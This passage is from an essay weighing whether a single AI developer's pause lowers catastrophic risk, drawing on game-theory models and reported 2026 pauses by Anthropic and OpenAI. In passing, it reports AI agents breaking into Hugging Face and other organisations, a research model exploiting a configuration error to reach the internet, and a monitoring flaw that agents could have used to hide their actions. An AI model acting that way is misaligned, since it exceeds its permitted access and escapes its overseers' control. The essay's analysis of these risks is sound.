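If a follower is 100 units behind the leader, copying closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap each month and its own research closes another 2.5 units. A follower that had been keeping pace with the leader was therefore advancing 12.5 units a month and was eight months behind. Once the leader stops, the follower needs about sixteen months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap shrinks. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't need to copy catches up much faster, closing a six-month gap in 4.4 months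 in Gan's model.

The benefit depends heavily on what the leader does instead of building new systems. The next table shows where the first catastrophe comes from under several of the policies Gan simulated. (Some totals differ by a point because of rounding.)

| Leader's policy | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| One-year pause, computing power moved to safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% |
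| One-year pause, computing power sold to customers | 53% | 18% | 71% |
| Very slow development with much more safety research | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Slowing down whenever the monthly risk would pass a ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% |

Very slow development almost eliminates the danger from the leader's own systems, but the follower adds back about four-fifths of the risk the leader removes. The monthly ceiling is worse than racing because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. With no follower in the model, the same ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75 to 65 per cent. A company that measured only its own risk would therefore adopt a policy that made everyone less safe, which is the mistake Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

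These figures come from an illustrative scenario and depend heavily on Gan's assumption that the first country to complete the takeoff ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI defensively. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it too is complete, the one-year pause lowers the total risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. A company could rely on the larger benefit only if it believed that finishing first would let it protect everyone from its rivals' systems.

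In the model, matching could also be valuable even if it adds little at first. When both countries pause for a year, the risk is 27 per cent, only 2 points lower than when the leader pauses alone. But the leader can't pause alone for more than twelve months without giving up its lead, whereas a joint pause can last longer. After a two-year joint pause, the risk is 7 per cent, or 79 per cent if the follower's later development stays dangerous. R is therefore small if rivals only join a pause of fixed length, and much larger if matching allows a longer one.

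The timing of the pause also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the danger of keeping a model in use during a pause with the danger avoided afterwards, when extra computing power gets the developer through the later stages faster. A one-year pause at the start of the takeoff adds 0.028 to the accumulated hazard while the developer waits and avoids 0.201 later. The two amounts are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk because the model kept in use is more dangerous by then. This counts against waiting for unmistakable signs of danger before pausing.

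### Whether a rival has a reason to match

Gan's figures for a joint pause assume both sides comply. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

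The result depends on the danger of racing, which they express as a constant rate of disaster, λ. Let α be how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed. There are then three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not.
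- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and λ = 0.9, where the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. A firm with a small lead expects a payoff of 0.345 from racing. If it slows down to the speed of safety research, it expects 0.340 if its rival never slows down and, by the same formula, about 0.370 if its rival catches up and then slows down too. The leader should therefore slow down if the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 17 per cent, even if it cares only about its own profits. Harm to everyone else would be a further reason to slow down.

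Even when restraint works in this model, the follower keeps racing until it has caught up, so the leader has to give up its lead before the rival joins in. Anthropic's promise to delay lasts only while the company has a significant lead, and would therefore expire at about that point. A company that wants its rivals to match its restraint may have to hold back for longer than feels safe.

Secrecy makes this harder. Companies use models internally before releasing them, and a firm that can hide its progress for long enough gains more by racing while its rival holds back. Fudenberg and Koh find that when disaster is only moderately likely, restraint can last only if the delay between building a system and revealing it is short. Letting outsiders see a company's internal models could therefore raise m even if nobody's view of the danger changes.

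A developer may lose less by pausing than the expected-value model assumes. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose when it did. But a company can stop releasing models and still train more capable ones, so this is weak evidence of how investors would react to a pause in development.

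*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause, and calculates how great the danger must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. When the danger is that great, a state has reason to pause without any promise from its rival, as long as it believes the danger is real. A rival that doesn't believe this will carry on.

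### What survives of the nuclear argument

Lackey's factor of fifteen has no direct counterpart here, because it depended on a one-sided attack killing far fewer people than a full-scale war. A catastrophe caused by a careless follower's AI might kill as many as one caused by the company's own AI. The factor would then be 1, and a pause would raise expected deaths if it made catastrophe even slightly more likely.

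This changes what follows from believing that the worst outcome would be extremely bad. In the nuclear case, a larger W favoured disarming as long as disarming made war less likely, and few people other than supporters of deterrence doubted that it would. In the AI case, people disagree about whether w1 − w2 is above zero. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to want the whole industry to pause, but still needs an argument about f, m and k before asking one company to pause alone.

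If a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe, a large W makes the lesser outcome less important. If the chance of matching in the earlier example is 25 per cent, pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.6 points. Suppose it also raises the chance that a less careful rival leads from 40 to 70 per cent. Pausing still does less expected harm if a catastrophe is more than fifty times as bad as the other harms of that rival's lead. This condition seems easy to meet if the rival is another company with weaker safeguards. It is harder to meet if the rival's lead would help a dictatorship gain lasting control over other countries, which is much closer to what people feared from Soviet domination.

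Goodin's test, which depends only on whether a policy leaves disaster possible, doesn't help here either, because a single company can't make an AI catastrophe impossible while others can build the same systems.

Rearmament has a closer parallel, since a paused company might resume work when a rival is about to overtake it, just as a disarmed state might rebuild its weapons in a crisis. Resuming is much easier than rearming because the company still has its models, staff and chips. That limits what it loses by trying a pause, but it also means that f and R can vanish quickly. Rendall's worry about a rearmament race resembles the fear that AI development will restart in a rush. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the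 agreement ended. The paper's result in favour of early pauses assumes that danger rises only in proportion to speed. If danger rises faster, catching up after a pause could cancel some of the benefit.

The threat to resume can also discourage a rival from racing, much as the threat of retaliation was meant to discourage an attack, but the rival may likewise not believe it. In Gan's account of an agreed pause between two countries, a country that catches its rival cheating will restart only if the influence it would recover is worth the added cost and danger of a race. At the model's 80 per cent risk from racing, the leader would rather keep waiting, so its threat to restart is not believable for about the first six months. By then, safety research has made a race more survivable. A company convinced that racing would be a disaster may therefore have trouble making a rival believe it would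 race.

Gan's nuclear precedents are negotiated arms-control agreements and the inspections that supported them. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, studied three steps that governments took without waiting for an agreement: the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests in 1985, and the presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991. It notes that such steps are quick and flexible and can start to rebuild trust, but usually lack shared monitoring. The United States kept testing throughout Gorbachev's moratorium, but in 1991 Gorbachev reciprocated President Bush's cuts to short-range nuclear weapons within about a week. The countries that took these steps all kept nuclear arsenals, so the steps are better precedents for a limited pause than for giving up the race.

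### A short pause as a test

McMahan thought the United States should test the Soviet response with deep cuts before disarming completely. A company could similarly pause for three months and extend the pause only if its rivals joined.

Suppose the company thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that rivals would match a long pause, just below the break-even chance of 10 per cent. Rivals willing to match a long pause would match a short one 80 per cent of the time, and other rivals would do so 30 per cent of the time, perhaps for good publicity. If rivals match the short pause, the chance that they would match a long one rises to 19 per cent and the company should continue the pause. If they don't, the chance falls to 2 per cent and the company should end the pause.

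The test is much less useful if rivals sacrifice little by matching a short pause. If rivals who would refuse a long pause still match a short one 70 per cent of the time, a match raises the estimate only to 9 per cent, which is too low to justify continuing the pause. A company would learn more from a response that requires a larger sacrifice, such as rivals stopping a large training run and letting inspectors confirm it.

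Even a short pause leaves a developer that stays in the lead with less time to respond afterwards. That loss should be small if the pause is much shorter than the time a follower needs to catch up. A company level with its rivals would lose more from the same pause.

### What Kavka's rule would need

In the example with a 25 per cent chance of matching, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent if the company carries on and 7.4 per cent if it pauses. The chance that a less careful rival leads is 40 per cent if the company carries on and 70 per cent if it pauses. Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle requires adding the two chances, which gives 48 per cent for carrying on and 77.4 per cent for pausing, so it favours carrying on.

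That answer requires treating a less careful rival's lead as a disaster even when no catastrophe follows. If only a catastrophe counts, the principle favours pausing, because 7.4 is less than 8. The same problem arose with mild forms of Soviet domination, but it is worse here. Many people would call a careless company's lead a disaster only because of what might follow, and the chance of catastrophe already covers that.

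Kavka meant the principle for people who can only rank the probabilities. If a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe, a ranking alone can favour carrying on only if w2, the chance of catastrophe after a pause, is at least as large as d1, the chance that a less careful rival leads anyway. That condition is hard to meet for one company among several. In the example, d1 is 40 per cent and w2 is 7.4 per cent, so the order of the four probabilities doesn't show which total is lower.

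If only a catastrophe counts as a disaster, the company has to rank only two probabilities, w1 and w2. Which is larger depends on whether f × h + m × R is greater than k, and Anthropic and its critics disagree about that.

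## What rivals do when one developer holds back: the evidence so far

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work on new models, and their rivals had a chance to respond. These events bear directly on f (the share of a company's own risk that a pause removes), m (the chance that rivals match the pause), and k (the risk added when the company loses influence). But they are weak evidence about a long pause, because the companies stopped for only weeks, kept much of their research going, and were mostly reacting to their own accidents.

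### How soon a follower catches up

If a rival builds the same systems a few weeks later, a pause by the leading company may do little to reduce risk. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay was a large sacrifice, so he had a reason to make the leads sound short.

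Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if Chinese developers had to advance the frontier themselves after catching up. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, but thinks America's lead is far shorter than the many years he considers necessary.

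Google's difficulties in 2026 show that the AI frontier can advance without one of its largest developers. In September, The Information reported in *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* that Google had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI but was close to releasing a new flagship. Google never stopped work, though, so its return is weak evidence of how quickly a company could recover from a pause.

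Anthropic is a closer case. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Anthropic could keep developing its next models during those months, and rivals had no public version of Mythos to copy. A company that also stopped development would presumably have lost its lead faster.

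To see how a short lead affects f, suppose a company stops for three years, the danger from its systems would have been spread evenly over that time, and a follower's systems pose the same danger as soon as it catches up. If catching up takes three months, the pause removes 3/36 of the danger, or about 8 per cent. The table applies such shares to the earlier invented example, in which the company's own systems account for 3 points of risk, matching by rivals would remove another 4, and lost influence adds 0.7.

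| Time the follower needs | Share of the company's risk removed (f) | Break-even chance of matching (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8% | 11% |
| 6 months | 17% | 5% |
| 12 months | 33% | no matching needed |

Matching becomes unnecessary once the follower needs more than about 8.4 months to catch up. In Gan's model, a six-month lead lasted twelve months once the leader stopped. If the same ratio held here, a lead of a little over four months would be enough. Amodei's "a few months" is too vague to show whether a real company's lead would be that long.

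A follower also probably would not take on *all* the danger, because each developer can have its own accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed between July and September 2026. If one of the four had stopped work a year earlier, its own break-ins would not have happened, but the other three would probably still have had theirs. A pause removes the risk from a company's own accidents however close its rivals are, unless they win its customers and run more copies of their own models.

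A short, partial pause removes much less risk. In November Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) by at least six weeks. Lifland's modelling suggests that this delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. Three days is about 0.3 per cent of three years, so with a 3-point risk the pause would remove less than a hundredth of a point.

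The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continued. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts that smaller-scale research will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all. He and Lifland may both be right, since a delay of weeks to Anthropic's next model could have little effect on when somebody first builds a dangerous one.

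Anthropic also decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that applying this rule throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the same two milestones by about 2 months and by 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are medians of very uncertain estimates, but they suggest that a short wait at every step slows progress more than one longer delay to a single stage of training.

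Anthropic wanted its delay to improve security and safety as well as give it time. It is training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal, and UA.News reports that it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. Better security could make Anthropic's own systems safer and also raise f, because a rival that can't steal a model has to build one.

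In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two before AI models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (getting the models to behave as people intend). A company with a lead of a few months probably can't gain that much time unless its rivals slow down too.

### Pauses that followed accidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Anthropic then paused some of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

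| When | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| August to September | Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | Unauthorised actions by AI agents in tests |
| September, until 1 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model gained internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' safety concerns |
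| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of safety; no accident |

OpenAI and Anthropic may each have paused in August because of their own accidents, although Anthropic's pause looks like a response to OpenAI's. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. OpenAI's example may have made Anthropic's decision easier, but we can't tell whether Anthropic would have paused without it, or whether a company with no accident would have paused at all.

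OpenAI's September pause was broader. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Associated Press reported the pause around 25 September. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that wanted to join the pause had about a week before it ended, and for the next three weeks might have thought OpenAI was still holding back.

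Anthropic may have decided on its November delay during that time. In its investor prospectus, filed on 26 October, it said it had "recently" chosen to delay the new model. Given the timing, OpenAI's pause could have influenced the decision, but Amodei attributed the delay to his company's need for better security and alignment.

The response to GPT-6.1 Astra is no easier to interpret. Six weeks after OpenAI halted its release, Anthropic released the new models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Later in November, Anthropic held back the general release of some newer models until it had better safeguards against misuse. We can't infer much about m from either decision, because a company that withholds a model for misbehaving gives its rivals no particular reason to withhold theirs. A pause based on a danger common to all such models would be a better test.

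### A delay without an accident

The November delay most closely resembles the pause in the calculation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Later the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz reports no new delay by OpenAI.

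That essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, describes the September pause as a real competitive sacrifice, which the company made without knowing whether its rivals kept to comparable standards. So OpenAI was willing to stop alone briefly after seeing the danger in its own systems, but it might not stop because Anthropic had seen a danger in Anthropic's systems.

Rivals could not have matched the delay within a few hours, but they could have learned of it from the prospectus five weeks earlier. If none of them slowed down in those weeks, that is slight evidence that m is low. The evidence is only slight because Anthropic mentioned the delay among the risks to its business, in a passage warning investors that safety measures might slow it relative to competitors. Rivals were unlikely to read that as an invitation to slow down too.

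Rivals also had no way to check the delay. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training actually starts. The blog still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a rival might want better evidence than that before giving up six weeks of its own.

Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. We can learn nothing about m from such a promise if every company is waiting for the others. The November delay had no such condition, so it is more informative, but it was also small enough for the company to bear without help from its rivals.

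Anthropic's share price is little help in judging what the delay cost. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares anyway.

### Matching a promise or a practice

Rivals have been quicker to match Anthropic's statements and safety practices than to match its delay. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match that commitment.

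A company can agree with Amodei without pausing, because he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His proposed limits on progress would require several companies to act together, and he noted that some forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support. Altman therefore matched the one step a company could take alone. This shows some willingness to follow a rival, but the step is a much smaller sacrifice than a long pause.

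Even that commitment has been hard to carry out. Mowshowitz praises both companies for making it, but says they have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Outside review can still be useful. In October the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

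Anthropic may deserve only part of the credit for OpenAI's openness. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, before Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, so OpenAI had a reason to work with outsiders whatever Anthropic did.

In late September the US government brought more companies into a voluntary accord on AI safety. On 3 December officials met with Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying it out (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. None of these milestones requires a company to stop or slow its training.

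These practices could still make a later pause easier to match, since secrecy was one of the obstacles to restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Amodei similarly calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. Evaluators would help most if they could watch training itself and were free to tell other companies whether it had stopped. They would do much less to raise m if they could see only finished models or had to keep their findings secret.

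Amodei doesn't rely on rivals to match a developer's restraint voluntarily. UA.News quotes him as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance. He also calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Lifland would use a pause to find out whether that fear is justified. He wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, development would resume as slowly as possible without letting China win. We can't learn from the pauses of 2026 how China would respond to this, because none of them stopped AI research at even one company.

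### Influence from the front

Amodei argues for a large k because of what he calls the Race to the Top, in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. His evidence comes from recruiting. When people join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

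This is plausible, but Amodei is judging the success of his own company's strategy, and he names neither the practices nor the rivals that adopted them. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice that mattered little to them, giving other companies a false impression of what attracts staff.

k depends only on the influence a company *loses* by pausing. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. A company that fell from first place to third after a three-month pause would therefore keep some of its influence, and might gain some if people admired it for stopping. After several years without a competitive model, it would have much more trouble attracting the customers and researchers the argument depends on.

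Staying ahead can also make rivals less safe. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz thinks this makes Anthropic's strategy a poor tradeoff, since he considers even its best safety practices badly inadequate. If a leader's progress pushes others to hurry, its pause would relieve some of that pressure, so the net value of k could be small or even negative.

Governments may respond to frontier models more than to advice from the companies that build them. Amodei has written that Claude Mythos Preview, which exposed serious risks to cybersecurity, proved that AI models matter to national strategy. Combs (2026) reports in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* that the White House abruptly moved towards limits on the latest models in June 2026. By July, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier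 AI*, it was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The order of events fits the idea that a frontier model can change what a government does. But another company's model with the same abilities might have had the same effect, and if nobody had built one, the government would have had less to restrict. This counts towards k only if a less careful developer would have hidden what its model could do, or released it without warning anyone.

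An accident at a rival seems to have affected Anthropic's position more than any rival's good example. In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a pause because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By September 2026, he wanted the whole industry to slow down, both because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, and he urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

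If other executives think the same way, m depends more on what rivals believe about the danger than on which company pauses. A company that paused because of something it found in its own models could then make its rivals more likely to pause too by letting them examine the evidence.
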